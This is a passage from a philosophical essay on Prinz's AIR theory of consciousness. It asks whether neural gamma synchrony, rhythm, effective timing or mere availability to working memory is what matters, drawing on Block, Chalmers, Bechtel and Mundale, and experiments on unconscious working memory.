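At 40 megahertz, the circuit runs a million times faster than at 40 hertz. Half a cycle lasts 12.5 billionths of a second, about the time a signal takes to travel through 2.5 meters of ordinary cable, so adding that much cable to the pear's path could let its signal through. Yates sets no limit on frequency. Polger and Shapiro deny that a fast watch and a slow watch are different realizers of a watch, and they might say the same about these circuits. On the strict reading of Prinz, the faster circuit fails two requirements, because it has no neurons and its frequency is too high. But it would still select a signal in the same way, as long as the parts connected to it could keep up.

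The digital simulation stores phases as numbers. Suppose it takes one second to calculate each simulated millisecond, so a 25-millisecond cycle takes 25 seconds. During each second, it updates the phases of the apple signal, the pear signal and the receiver, one after another. It may calculate that the apple signal and the receiver have the ideal timing even though it never processes them at the same moment. Pausing the simulation for a week in the middle of a cycle wouldn't change the result.

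The program lets the apple through because the apple's stored phase falls within the window. Changing the pear's stored phase could let the pear through, so the stored phases do select the signal. At full speed, some voltages in the computer's memory might also repeat a pattern 40 times a second. But those voltages would not influence one another's timing as coupled oscillators do, because the program's arithmetic would keep them in step. Yates requires the oscillations in potential to carry the representation and to synchronize through their connections, so the simulation does not meet his condition at either speed. For Ruffini, by contrast, the simulation and the circuit could compute the same thing.

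Most transformers don't even represent a phase for the apple or the pear, though some unusual designs add phases. The clock in the processor is a real oscillation in electrical potential, but it doesn't meet Yates's condition because it represents neither fruit.

Running Pasqualetti and Guo's design on physical oscillators instead of an ordinary chip could change this result, even if the network gave the same answers.

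## What does a functional version of the theory gain and give up?

The AIR theory's description of attention determines whether it matters that a machine's oscillators are physical or only calculated. Prinz's full statement includes neurons, a frequency band and a timing relation, and a restated theory could drop any of them. Each omission lets the theory cover more systems but leaves more to explain about how they select information. Prinz would also find it harder to answer an experiment in which people use information about something they say they did not see.

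### Four versions of the condition

Each version completes the sentence "An intermediate-level representation becomes conscious when and only when ...".

1. Neural gamma: the neurons that carry it fire in synchrony in the gamma band, and thereby make it available to working memory.
2. Rhythmic synchrony: the parts that carry it oscillate in synchrony, in any material and at any frequency, and thereby make it available to working memory.
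3. Effective timing: the signals that carry it arrive at times that let them act together on a receiver, with or without a rhythm, and thereby make it available to working memory.
4. Availability: some process, of any kind, makes it available to working memory.

A system that meets one version also meets every version below it in the list. The effective timing and availability versions redescribe synchrony by something it does, and they don't require oscillations. The rhythmic synchrony version still requires oscillations and drops only the requirements for neurons and the gamma frequency.

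The timing of signals can make them effective even without a rhythm. In the earlier example of a target cell that needs 150 spikes close together, two groups of 100 neurons could make the cell fire by spiking together once, when a picture flashes on a screen. The cell fires because the spikes arrive together, but they don't repeat, so they have no frequency.

The table assumes that every system has intermediate-level representations and something that counts as a working memory, which is a large assumption for most of them.

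| System | Neural gamma | Rhythmic synchrony | Effective timing | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain, if attention works as Prinz proposes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fruit fly, if its 20 to 30 hertz rhythm selects what it attends to | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Analog circuit that selects by phase | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spiking chip that selects by single volleys | No | No | Yes | Yes |
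| Digital simulation of oscillators | No | No | No | Yes |
| Transformer | No | No | No | Yes |
| Human brain, if attention works only by raising firing rates | No | No | No | Yes |

The digital simulation fails the effective timing version because its result does not depend on when anything physically happens. Someone might object that simulated time should count. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, explain why this is hard to settle. Computer scientists usually define an algorithm by its sequence of states, without specifying how long each state lasts. A theory that requires real timing therefore conflicts with a strict reading of computational functionalism, the view that computational organization determines consciousness. But it arguably fits the general idea behind that view, since it is still about how a system processes information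 and not what the system is made of. A functionalist of this sort could therefore deny that an ordinary digital computer could be conscious.

### What the theory gains

The most obvious gain is that the theory can apply to more than brains like ours. It would no longer rule out a machine for lacking neurons or a fly for having a slower rhythm, so researchers would have to find out how each selects information.

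The theory would also survive more possible experimental results, though some versions would survive more than others. If brains sometimes use beta synchrony to do the same job, the rhythmic synchrony version could still be true. If people can attend to a face without any rhythm in the neurons that represent it, that version is wrong, but the effective timing version could still be true. If coherence is a by-product and spike timing makes no difference to attention, only the availability version is left.

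A version of the theory that survives more results also predicts less. The neural gamma version predicts what an electrode should record when a person sees an apple, but the availability version makes no prediction about the recording, so experiments on rhythms could never count against it.

Another reason to restate the theory is that a good explanation leaves out details that make no difference. We can find them with the test Mole applied to the duct tape, asking what would happen without a given detail. In the apple and pear example, a rhythm of 45 hertz instead of 40 would make no difference as long as the apple's spikes still arrived in the receiver's window. The explanation of why the apple wins therefore has to include the timing but not the exact frequency. It can also leave out the neurons if something else could send pulses with the same effect.

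This test favors effective timing over neural gamma, but it also counts against a theory stated only in terms of availability. "The apple's signal became available" describes the result without explaining why the pear's signal failed. Such a theory describes what attention achieves but not how, so it no longer provides a mechanism.

A more basic limit to this argument is that the test shows which details explain selection, while Prinz wants to explain experience. A detail that doesn't affect which fruit is selected might still affect what seeing it is like, or whether seeing it is like anything. Someone who believes that consciousness depends only on selection will think this unlikely, but the test doesn't rule it out.

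### Comparing minds and brains at the same grain

Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argue that mental states seem multiply realizable partly because philosophers mistakenly describe mental states and brain states at different levels of detail. Philosophers describe mental states coarsely, so different creatures seem to share them, but brain states finely, so the same creatures seem to differ.

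Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in a conference version of the paper, use Putnam's example of hunger in humans and octopuses. Hunger is the same state in both if it is defined as whatever makes an animal look for food. But humans and octopuses look for different foods, in different ways and in different conditions, so their hunger differs when it is described in finer detail. Their brains can also be alike or different depending on the description. Neuroscientists regularly use coarse descriptions to compare species. For example, Korbinian Brodmann had studied 55 species from 11 orders of mammals when he published his map of the cortex in 1909, and he gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded across species.

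A similar mismatch can occur in comparisons between brains and artificial networks when we describe attention coarsely, as favoring some information, but describe its mechanisms in detail. Someone might then argue that attention is multiply realizable because humans do it with gamma and transformers do it with arithmetic. If we describe the mechanisms coarsely too, they no longer differ, because both give some signals more influence than others. If we instead describe attention in detail, human attention includes facts such as how reaction times vary with the phase at which spikes arrive. A transformer has nothing like that, so it would differ from a human in its attention as well as in its mechanism.

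Bechtel and Mundale's argument therefore requires both halves of Prinz's theory to have the same grain, whether coarse or fine. The theory says that a certain kind of firing makes information available to working memory. If we replace "gamma synchrony in neurons" with "any effective timing" but keep "working memory" as the name of a particular system in the human brain, no machine will ever meet the condition. A functional account of attention also needs a functional account of working memory.

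The blog post *What is "the grain problem"?* objects that grain is a clear idea in psychology but not in biology. Vision, color vision and trichromatic vision form a steadily finer series, but it is hard to name the matching series of biological realizers. This objection is fair for brains in general but matters less for synchrony, because the four versions form such a series by dropping one requirement at a time. Finding the matching series for working memory is harder, because psychologists disagree about its requirements.

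Bechtel and Mundale also limit their conclusion in two ways. They think psychological functions are unlikely to be multiply realized "at least within organic life forms", which leaves machines aside. They also hold that the right grain depends on why someone is making the comparison. A surgeon who wants to avoid damaging a patient's speech needs a finer description of the brain than a biologist comparing mammals. For a theory of consciousness, the right grain would be the one at which differences in the system correspond to differences in experience. Prinz tried to find this grain with his argument from quality space, but the argument supported the pattern of activity more than the rhythm.

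### Remembering what one did not see

Prinz needs neural facts most when he has to say what working memory is. *Working memory without consciousness* (Soto, Mäntylä and Silvanto, 2011) challenged the assumption that working memory holds only conscious information. *Working Memory and Consciousness* (Persuh, LaRock and Berger, 2018) describes the 2011 paper's four experiments. Participants briefly saw a small patch of stripes, which a second pattern then hid, and tried to remember how the stripes were tilted. Up to 5 seconds later, they saw another patch and judged how its tilt differed from that of the first. They also rated how well they had seen the first patch, from 1 (not at all) to 4.

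On the trials they rated 1, participants got more than half the answers right, which is better than guessing. This was true in all four experiments, including when they saw a distracting pattern during the delay or had to remember two patches. If working memory held the tilt of a patch that participants never consciously saw, then a representation can be available to working memory without being conscious, and the AIR theory is false.

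The effect is small but has been replicated. *Replicating the unconscious working memory effect* (Vadillo, Soto and colleagues, 2026) repeated the task with 531 people in 19 laboratories, using a 2-second delay and 720 trials per person. People were right on 55 percent of the trials they rated as unseen.

One explanation is that people sometimes had a faint glimpse and still chose 1 because they were cautious. Persuh and colleagues consider this the main weakness of the original study, in which participants reported seeing the patch on about half of the trials. In the replication, people who detected the patch better also did slightly better on the memory task, with a correlation of 0.23, which gives the objection some support. But the statistical model predicted that a person who could not detect the patch at all would still be right 52.1 percent of the time, which is significantly above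 chance. This effect is small, but it is hard to explain by faint glimpses.

Prinz gave a different reply to the 2011 study. He accepted that the patch was unconscious but denied that working memory held it. He proposed that people kept the tilt in fragile visual short-term memory, a separate store that holds detailed images for a few seconds. Mole notes that the evidence for two stores includes physical and psychological interventions that disrupt them differently. For example, magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex had different effects on the two stores in a 2011 experiment by Ilja Sligte and colleagues.

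Mole points out that this reply depends heavily on the brain. Prinz does not deny that the participants' guesses were deliberate judgments, or that information about the unseen patch influenced them. By a functional standard, a store that lets information guide deliberate judgments over several seconds looks a lot like working memory. Prinz excludes it because he identifies working memory partly by its neural properties.

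Prinz identifies working memory in the brain, so he also doesn't need to define it by what it does. Psychologists often define it as a store that serves "executive control", which Mole thinks could make the AIR theory circular. If executive control means control by a conscious person, the theory explains consciousness by saying that information becomes available to someone conscious. A looser definition could wrongly include the neglect patient who preferred the house without flames, because she used information about the fire, together with her wishes, to make a choice. The definition has to exclude her case without mentioning that she was unaware of the flames. Mole suggests it might do so on the grounds that she could not direct any action at the flames themselves, but Prinz doesn't develop such an account.

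The theory uses neural facts in a similar way elsewhere. In vision, Prinz can identify the intermediate level by its contents, such as whole shapes seen from one side. Introspection helps less with taste, so according to Mole, Prinz relies on anatomy and points to part of the insula, a region folded inside the cortex. A functional version would need another way to identify the intermediate stage of tasting and its counterpart in a machine with chemical sensors.

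### How good is the neural criterion?

Prinz's reply would be a strong reason to keep the neural detail if scientists could reliably tell working memory from other stores by looking at the brain. Persuh and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that they can. Researchers long thought that neurons in the prefrontal cortex held information by continuing to fire during the delay. In later studies, researchers could read remembered information from the primary visual cortex, even when overall activity there was not raised. In other experiments, the trace of an item disappeared from brain recordings while people attended to something else, yet they could recall the item when cued, possibly because the connections between neurons had stored it. Some researchers now think that almost any part of the brain can hold the contents of working memory.

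Unseen items may also leave traces in regions that Prinz would associate with working memory. Persuh and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study by Bergström and Eriksson, who could tell from activity in the prefrontal and occipital cortex whether a hidden object had been present. The participants' memory in the scanner was no better than chance, so the study is weak evidence that they had a usable memory of the object. Still, it shows that a neural criterion could include unseen items.

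Prinz's case for a separate store rested partly on neural evidence. Persuh and colleagues report that he also cited the lack of any decline in performance over delays of up to 5 seconds, because working memory seems to decay after about 4. This argument is weak because the fragile store is also supposed to decay over several seconds, so steady performance would be surprising in either store. Some psychologists also doubt that the fragile store is separate from iconic memory, which holds a detailed image for a fraction of a second.

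### The reply in the coarser versions

On the rhythmic synchrony version, Prinz could still say that the unseen patch was unconscious because its signal reached a memory store without synchrony. This would fit the finding by Melloni and colleagues that visible words produced more long-distance synchrony than invisible ones. But the experiments on unseen patches relied on people's answers, and nobody has shown that the signal in them reached memory without synchrony. The reply would also change the theory, because two representations could be equally available for judgment while only the one that arrived by synchrony was conscious. Prinz would then have to explain why synchrony matters when both are equally available.

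The effective timing version makes this reply less plausible. A patch that appears suddenly on a screen probably produces a volley of spikes that arrive together at later areas, and the pattern that hides the patch comes too late to prevent this. If that volley is how the tilt got into memory, the unseen patch met the condition. Prinz could add that the timing must stay effective for longer, perhaps a few tenths of a second, but without evidence for that limit he would be choosing it just to save the theory.

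On the availability version, how the tilt got into memory does not matter. The only reply left is that the store works differently from working memory, and researchers have suggested several possible differences.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that the participants only had to store the tilt, whereas working memory also lets people change what they are holding. Persuh and colleagues agree that working memory differs from simpler stores because people can manipulate the items in it, but they don't require that people actually do so. By this standard, someone who could imagine the hidden stripes turned by 90 degrees and then compare them with the second patch would be using working memory. In the 2011 task, participants only compared the two patches. Whether this counts as manipulation is debatable, since they used the stored tilt to work out an answer.

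Another difference may be that people can't give priority to unseen items. *Nonconscious information can be identified as task-relevant but not prioritized* describes an experiment where a cue indicated which of two pictures mattered. The brain kept only the relevant picture when both were visible but kept both when they were invisible, although people could still use the relevant one with better-than-chance accuracy. This would suit Prinz, because it suggests that attention works differently on seen and unseen information.

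Working memory also has a limited capacity, so a store that holds extra items without competing for space may not be working memory. *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* reports an experiment in which 21 people remembered the position of a hidden target along with either one digit or five. On trials in which they had not seen the target, they chose its exact position 25.6 percent of the time, compared with the 5 percent expected from guessing. They could therefore retain something about the target while working memory held the digits. But digits are verbal and positions are visual, so the two might not compete much even within working memory.

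These experiments suggest how to state the reply without referring to neurons. Working memory would be a limited store whose contents a system can transform and rank by importance to a task, and the unseen patch would be in a store that doesn't allow this. The definition doesn't mention a conscious person, so it avoids Mole's circle and could apply to a machine. It would also exclude the neglect patient if the flames could influence her choice but she couldn't use them in any other way.

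However, this definition depends on results that could change. If people turned out to be able to rotate unseen stripes in their minds, a defender of the availability version could reply only that they had really seen the stripes. Soto and Silvanto (2016), in *Is conscious awareness needed for all working memory processes?*, already defend unconscious working memory on a functional definition, and they suggest that working memory is probably not a single thing. If so, Prinz's claim that the term names one specific system would be false, which would be a problem for every version of the theory.

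### Too liberal or too chauvinist

A functional version can also be too inclusive. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) calls a theory liberal if it attributes mental states to things that lack them, and chauvinist if it denies them to things that have them. Block argues that every version of functionalism has one fault or the other.

In Block's example of liberalism, a rich man gains control of Bolivia's economy and arranges its credits, debits and growth rates so that they cause one another in the same pattern as his own mental states. A theory that defines inputs, outputs and inner states only by their relations to one another implies that this economy has a mind like his. Block thinks any theory with this result must be wrong.

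The availability version may count some ordinary devices as conscious. A phone camera might outline the faces in front of it, pick the nearest and store its outline for two seconds while it adjusts the focus. The outline shows a whole face from one point of view, so it resembles an intermediate-level representation. The phone can display the stored outline or use it to decide when to take the picture. If that store counts as a working memory, this version implies that the camera is conscious of the face, which few people would accept.

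Requiring synchrony would exclude the phone, but seemingly for the wrong reason. An engineer could replace the part that picks the face with a circuit of coupled oscillators, and the camera would then meet the rhythmic synchrony version. It would be strange to think that this gave the phone experiences if it had none before. Effective timing is no better at excluding simple devices. A bank vault that opens only when two people turn their keys in the same second also responds to signals because they arrive together. The vault fails to count as conscious because it has no perceptual representations and no working memory.

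Requiring a richer working memory, whose contents the system could use for many different purposes, would exclude the phone more naturally. But the more closely the definition copies human memory, the greater the risk of chauvinism. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, enjoy our films and write novels that we enjoy, although their psychology works quite differently from ours. A designer can trade storage for computation, and the Martians might store little and compute a lot. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they think and enjoy things.

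Such Martians would be a problem for Prinz even on the coarsest version of his theory, because they might hold almost nothing in memory and work out each answer again from what is in front of them. The availability version could then count the phone as conscious and the Martian as unconscious, which would make it both liberal and chauvinist. Requiring neural gamma avoids counting the phone as conscious, but it excludes the Martians simply because they have no gamma.

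Block's charges don't show which version is correct, because they depend on judgments about the disputed cases. The judgment about Bolivia is stronger than the one about the camera, and most people's judgments about a sophisticated machine would be weaker still. Block tentatively suggests that the physical nature of a brain's information processing might determine the qualities of experience. This would favor a finer version of the theory, but not gamma over any other physical detail.

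### Choosing a level without assuming the answer

Block considers defining mental states by a "universal psychology" that covers every creature with a mind, but it is hard to know which creatures to include before the theory exists. If we include machines, we will look for what they share with us and probably arrive at something like availability. If we leave them out, we could make neurons part of the definition.

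Other sciences face this problem too, and Block notes that they begin with a rough idea of what they are studying and revise it as they find useful generalizations. For consciousness, beginning with people and other mammals would not tell us which version to choose, because they satisfy all four if Prinz is right about their brains. The versions disagree only about cases such as flies and machines, and we don't already know whether those are conscious.

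Chin, in *Artificial Consciousness*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Prinz himself wrote in 2003 that we have to remain agnostic about artificial experience even if scientific theories of consciousness succeed, because behavioral tests cannot distinguish a person from a machine that behaves identically. Chin adds that looking for the best explanation doesn't help either. Whether consciousness is the neural process or the more abstract function, we need the function to explain why the machine behaves as we do, and the neural process to explain how humans carry out that function. Both theories use the same two structures, so neither is simpler, and choosing one classifies the machine "by fiat".

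This argument is strong against anyone who hopes that simplicity will decide between the two versions, but it assumes that both structures are equally well connected with consciousness in humans. If experiments showed that experience could continue without gamma while attention still worked, the neural version would lose that connection, and the functional version would be better supported. Experiments so far have not clearly favored either version.

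Chin proposes that researchers stop looking for one correct level and name each kind separately. Biologists already do this with species. Some define a species by whether its members can breed together, others by common ancestry or by the environment they are adapted to, and they choose the definition that suits their research. Similarly, a scientist could study "neurofunctional states", which only creatures with the right neurons have, and "functional states", which some machines might share.

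This advice helps keep research clear, and it agrees with Bechtel and Mundale's view that the right grain depends on the purpose. The comparison with species has a limit, though. Once a biologist knows which organisms interbreed and which share an ancestor, there may be nothing more to learn about whether they are one species, but someone who knows that a machine has the functional state but not the neurofunctional one can still wonder whether the machine feels anything. Chin acknowledges that the new names leave open what it is like to have these states and what we would owe a machine that had them.

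### A working assumption or a claim about consciousness

One use of a functional version is as a working assumption that lets researchers ask whether a system meets the AIR theory's conditions at a stated level. Suppose they find that a delivery robot selects some of what its cameras detect and holds it in a store that it can use for many tasks. They can conclude that if the AIR theory is correct and availability is the right level, the robot is conscious. They don't have to believe either assumption to draw this conclusion.

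The functional version, taken as a claim about what consciousness is, drops the second condition. Its defenders must explain why the unseen patch was unconscious, why the phone camera is too, and why a process with the same result as gamma synchrony would produce the same experience. Neither the experiments on attention nor Prinz's theory, read as an explanation of human brains, can explain the last of these.

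The working assumption is therefore much easier to justify, but it becomes misleading if people forget its condition. Block's principle is that if our only reason to think something has a mind is that someone built it to work as we do, then differences in how it works underneath are reasons for doubt. So as long as we don't know which details matter, we have less reason to think a robot is conscious if it meets only the availability version than if it also selects by effective timing. The principle does not require a mind to resemble ours in every detail.

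Finding that a system fails a version of the theory can be more informative than finding that it meets one. The four versions are nested, so a system fails all of them if nothing in it makes perceptual representations available to a working memory. If any of these versions of the AIR theory is right, that system is not conscious. Researchers can conclude this without deciding whether gamma matters, but they still have to decide what counts as a working memory.

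## What could show whether the neural detail matters?

To find out whether neurons, a rhythm or only a function matters for consciousness, researchers need a case in which one is present without the others. Philosophers have imagined silicon chips gradually replacing the neurons in someone's brain. Experimenters might create another case by disrupting synchrony in a person who can still select and use information. In both cases we would have to judge the person's experience largely from their speech and behavior, which depend on function.

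### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) uses the imagined case to defend organizational invariance, the principle that if a system is conscious, any other system with the same functional organization has exactly the same experiences. A functional organization consists of a number of parts, the states each part can be in, and rules for how those states depend on one another and on outside input. The description has to be detailed enough to determine how the system would behave. For a brain, Chalmers thinks a description of every neuron is probably enough, and a coarser one might be.

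He supposes that the principle is false and argues that this has implausible consequences:

1. Suppose that Robot, a silicon copy of a person, has the same functional organization as the person but no experience.
2. A series of small steps could turn the person into a copy of Robot. At each step, a chip replaces a neuron and responds to every input as the neuron would, so the functional organization never changes.
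3. Somewhere in the series, experience must either disappear suddenly or fade away.
4. Sudden disappearance is implausible, because replacing one neuron would then extinguish a whole field of experience. No known law of nature has a break like that.
5. Fading is implausible too, because someone in the middle of the series would be conscious and rational but badly wrong about their own experience.
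6. So Robot is probably conscious after all.

Chalmers calls the person in the middle Joe and imagines him at a basketball game. Joe praises the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains about the noise, though he hears only a distant rumble. His functional organization has not changed, so he cannot notice the mistake, because noticing it would change how he thinks.

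John Searle imagined a different outcome, in which the patient realizes in horror that he is going blind while he hears himself calmly say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could correspond to the horror, because the remaining neurons work as before and the chips do what the missing neurons would have done.

A second version of the argument concerns what an experience is like. If silicon could change red experiences to blue ones, two stages in the series would differ in at most a tenth of the brain but have noticeably different experiences. Surgeons could install the silicon circuit for that tenth beside the original and connect both to a switch. Each flip would change the person's experience of the apple on the desk from red to blue or back again, but the person would notice nothing. Chalmers once thought this version was stronger, but he now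 prefers the fading version, according to *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025).

Chalmers argues only that the laws of nature probably don't allow a copy without experience. He accepts that such a copy is conceivable, and he does not regard either version of the argument as a proof.

### Which details would the chips preserve?

If the argument works, it counts against requiring neurons but does not show that synchrony is unnecessary. Suppose chips replace the cells that carry the sight of an apple, and each chip sends its pulses exactly when its neuron would have. The chips fire together 40 times a second, and their pulses reach the receiver while it is excitable. Robot therefore has the rhythm without neurons and meets the rhythmic synchrony version of Prinz's theory as well as the two coarser ones.

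To test the rhythm itself, the surgeons would have to replace a larger part of the brain with something that has no rhythm. For example, one digital chip could receive the signals for the apple and the pear, calculate which should win, and send the result to working memory at the right moment. The rest of the brain would receive the same signals as before, so the person's behavior would stay the same.

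Chalmers's principle could cover this case too, because it requires only enough detail to determine behavior. But the argument is weaker here. When a chip replaces a single neuron, it is hard to see what could change the person's beliefs. A chip that replaces a large network also replaces many internal steps, and some of those steps might be part of noticing or judging something. Someone who thought so could accept that a chip can replace each neuron but deny that a single chip can replace the whole circuit.

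### Is an exact duplicate possible?

Step 2 assumes that a chip could do exactly what a neuron does. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, doubts that anything physically very different from a neuron could. Besides sending spikes, neurons respond to chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue, such as nitric oxide, and to neighboring cells called astrocytes. Their activity also changes how they respond later. A chip that copied all this by simulating molecules would need an enormous amount of computation, since even one interaction between two proteins takes a lot of computation to simulate for less than a millisecond. Speed matters because what a mental state does often depends on how quickly it responds and how well its timing fits other processes.

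Godfrey-Smith, who credits Cao's influence, objects more generally in his 2023 talk that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes no sense, because functional similarity comes in degrees. If a process takes a millisecond longer in the chip, or two parallel processes are slightly less synchronized, the chip does something slightly different from the neuron. As chips replace more neurons, these differences build up in the brain and in behavior. So we have no reason to assume that experience would stay the same.

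Chalmers has replied that the duplicate does not need to be exact. Neurons are noisy, so the same input can produce a range of responses. If a chip's response falls within that range, it differs from the neuron's response no more than the neuron's own responses to that input differ from one another.

Godfrey-Smith answers that this kind of noise is part of how living cells work. Neurons also change through their own activity and never follow quite the same rules twice. Comparing single responses therefore misses effects that accumulate over time.

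Synchrony makes the problem with Chalmers's reply easier to see because it is a property of many neurons together. Suppose the apple group has 100 neurons, and the timing of each neuron's spikes varies independently with a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds. The group's average spike time then has a standard deviation of only about 0.2 milliseconds, because the early and late spikes mostly cancel out. Now suppose each neuron is replaced with a chip that always fires 2 milliseconds later than the neuron's average. No single chip does anything unusual, since a neuron would be at least that late about one time in six. But the group's average is now 2 milliseconds late, which is ten standard deviations and would almost never happen with the original neurons.

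In the apple example, the receiver's window closes 4 milliseconds after its peak, so a volley that is 2 milliseconds late still gets through. If the signal passed through three replaced groups in a row, it would be 6 milliseconds late and miss the window, unless the receiver's rhythm had shifted too. This would happen even though none of the groups would have fired fewer spikes, so a chip that counts as a good duplicate under a theory about firing rates can still fail under a theory about synchrony.

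Chalmers could repair his reply by requiring the chips to match the normal behavior of groups of neurons as well as single neurons. The chips would then have to preserve synchrony to within the brain's own variation, which seems a reasonable standard. If a shift of 0.1 milliseconds in a volley made a difference to experience, our experience would presumably change in the same way all the time. The repair does not address differences that accumulate through learning, although two healthy brains with the same starting point would also become different over time.

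Even if no chip could meet this standard, the principle could still be true because, as Mogensen points out, it is only the claim that if a functional duplicate is possible, the duplicate has the same experiences. Cao says her argument is compatible with this, because she is asking whether other materials could have the brain's organization. The objection does limit what we can conclude about machines from the principle. An ordinary artificial network is not a neuron-by-neuron copy of anyone, so the principle does not imply that it is conscious, however well it performs.

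### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Ned Block objects to the argument even if an exact duplicate is possible. According to Godfrey-Smith, Block thinks it begs the question to infer from unchanged behavior that experience has not changed, because the two sides disagree about whether experience could change while behavior stays the same.

Chalmers bases the inference on the claim that rational, conscious beings whose minds are working properly are generally right about their own experience, so Joe would be an extraordinary exception. He doesn't count patients who deny that they are blind as counterexamples, because their reasoning, unlike Joe's, is impaired.

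According to Mogensen, Block replied in 2023 that Joe's mind is not working properly, because the processes he uses to examine his experience are failing. Chalmers counts Joe as healthy because his functional organization is normal, but someone who thinks experience depends on neurons need not accept that standard. Ian Phillips's (2020) review of *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness* describes another of Block's examples, people who are paralyzed on one side and sincerely deny it. Block uses them as evidence that beliefs about experience can be very wrong. But these people have brain damage that helps explain their error. In Joe's case, the only explanation is that silicon cannot support experience, which is the claim in dispute.

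Block's charge therefore seems right about one part of the argument. The argument shows that anyone who thinks experience requires neurons must accept that a person could think normally and be completely wrong about their own experience. That is a real problem for the view, but whether it is serious enough to reject the view depends on how closely one already thinks experience and judgment are connected.

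Mogensen tries to avoid this problem by denying that experience must either disappear suddenly or fade. If admirers of a bronze statue of Aristotle gradually replaced tiny pieces of it with gold, it would at some point become unclear whether the statue was a bronze, but it would never become a bronze of someone else. Similarly, suppose an experience is a pattern of brain activity that extends over many regions. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is *brain* activity. It is then indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience or none at all, but he does not have a faded one.

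Mogensen's reply suits a theory like Prinz's in one way, because it is based on evidence that conscious experience involves synchronized activity across the brain. But it also requires that no part of the pattern could produce an experience on its own. If the surgeons replaced only the visual neurons, and the remaining neurons could still produce experiences of sounds and smells, Joe would be blind and not know it, and Chalmers's argument would apply again. Prinz ties each conscious perception to its own gamma vectorwave, which suggests that the experiences of sounds and smells would remain. To use Mogensen's reply, Prinz would have to say that a vectorwave produces experience only as part of a pattern across the whole brain.

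### Prinz on what science can find out

In 2003, Prinz himself discussed the silicon brain in "Level-headed mysterianism and artificial experience". Chin explains that Prinz described human consciousness at psychological, computational and neural levels. The first two match the AIR theory's account of attention and working memory. At the time, he described the neural level as a circuit connecting perceptual areas in the temporal cortex with areas for attention in the parietal cortex and for working memory in the frontal cortex, and gamma became central to it only later.

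In a healthy person all three descriptions are true together, so recording more people would not tell us which of them matters for consciousness.

Prinz's method for separating them is to look for "difference-makers". Researchers change one level, hold the others constant, and check whether consciousness changes. To test the neural level, they would replace neurons with chips while preserving the psychology and the computation. But the resulting person would still report pain and act as if they enjoyed sunsets, even if they had stopped having experiences, so the test couldn't show whether consciousness had changed.

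Prinz concludes that we can state sufficient conditions for consciousness and necessary ones, but never a set that is both. On his view, a system with the human psychology, computation and neurons is conscious, and one without the psychology is not. We cannot find out whether a system with the psychology but without the neurons is conscious. He calls this view "level-headed mysterianism". Mysterianism is the idea that some facts about consciousness are beyond our reach, and his version is "level-headed" because the mystery concerns which level matters, while science can still discover what happens at each one.

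Prinz's agnosticism in 2003 fits the explanation reading of his later theory much better than the identity reading. If gamma vectorwaves are part of the essence of consciousness, we know that the silicon person has no experience. Prinz would need a reason to have changed his mind, and his 2012 argument against multiple realizability does not supply one, because he claims there that judgments about merely possible creatures beg the question.

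The philosopher Tom McClelland also defends agnosticism, but on different grounds. He holds that we should believe only what the evidence supports. He argues that our evidence about consciousness comes from humans and does not tell us whether the right kind of AI could be conscious. He criticizes both cautious believers and cautious skeptics for going beyond that evidence. Unlike Prinz's claim, McClelland's covers only the present and the near future, so new evidence could overturn it.

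The philosopher David Papineau doubts that there is always a fact to discover. In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, he argues that our concepts of conscious states are too vague to pick out one material property. On this view, asking whether "seeing red" refers to the neural process or the function is like asking exactly how many grains make a heap. If he is right, no experiment could answer the question, but there would be no fact for us to miss. This is especially hard to accept about pain, because a creature seems either to be suffering or not.

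### Block's case for the realizer

Block thinks there may be some evidence from evolution, though not from experiments on people. In his 2025 article "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?", he argues that most theories of consciousness assume, without giving a reason, that the right functional role is enough, whatever realizes it.

Block's evidence concerns comb jellies, which may belong to the oldest surviving branch of animals. He says their nervous system is almost purely electrical, with chemical connections only where it meets the senses. All the animals that seem likely to be conscious, from insects to mammals, use both electrical and chemical signals, so perhaps consciousness needs both.

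We would also expect this evidence if chemical signals were simply useful. Godfrey-Smith, discussing an earlier form of the proposal, points out that chemical connections make it easier for a nervous system to rewire itself through experience. Animals that learn more could develop complex behavior, and perhaps consciousness, because of what the chemistry lets them do. Block considers this possibility and leaves it open.

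Even if Block were right, gamma might not matter. A comb jelly's electrical network could in principle oscillate, and an analog circuit can too, but neither would have the combination he has in mind.

The blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) objects that every realizer also has a causal role at a lower level, so the disagreement would be about which layer of function matters, and asks how anyone would know when they had found the right one. Gamma synchrony, for example, is a realizer of availability, but it is also a role that neurons, and perhaps circuits, can fill. Block can reply that perhaps only living tissue can perform the lower-level role, but he has not said which role that is.

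### Separating synchrony from selection

Gamma synchrony is easier to experiment on than silicon brains, because researchers can already influence spike timing, as they did in monkeys in 2025. But to learn whether synchrony matters for *experience*, they would have to change synchrony while leaving selection intact, or the reverse.

In one possible experiment, a device would randomly shift the timing of each spike from the neurons that represent an apple in a person's brain, which would destroy their common rhythm. Only about a third of the randomly timed spikes would arrive in the receiver's window, so the device would also have to add spikes, roughly tripling the total, to preserve selection. The experimenters would then check that the person could still compare the apple with other fruit, remember it for a few seconds and act on it.

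If the person could do all this and reported seeing the apple normally, synchrony would probably not be necessary for experience. The person would be a real counterpart of Joe, with an ordinary brain and no silicon. Anyone who still held the identity reading would have to claim that the person saw nothing, despite sincerely describing a red apple. Block's paralyzed patients show that such an error is possible, but it would be strange to believe in one just to preserve a theory. The explanation reading would be easier to defend, because it makes no prediction about people in whom another process does what gamma normally does. The patient who identified 99 faces and houses with little detectable gamma may be a natural example of such a person, if the electrodes did not miss the rhythm.

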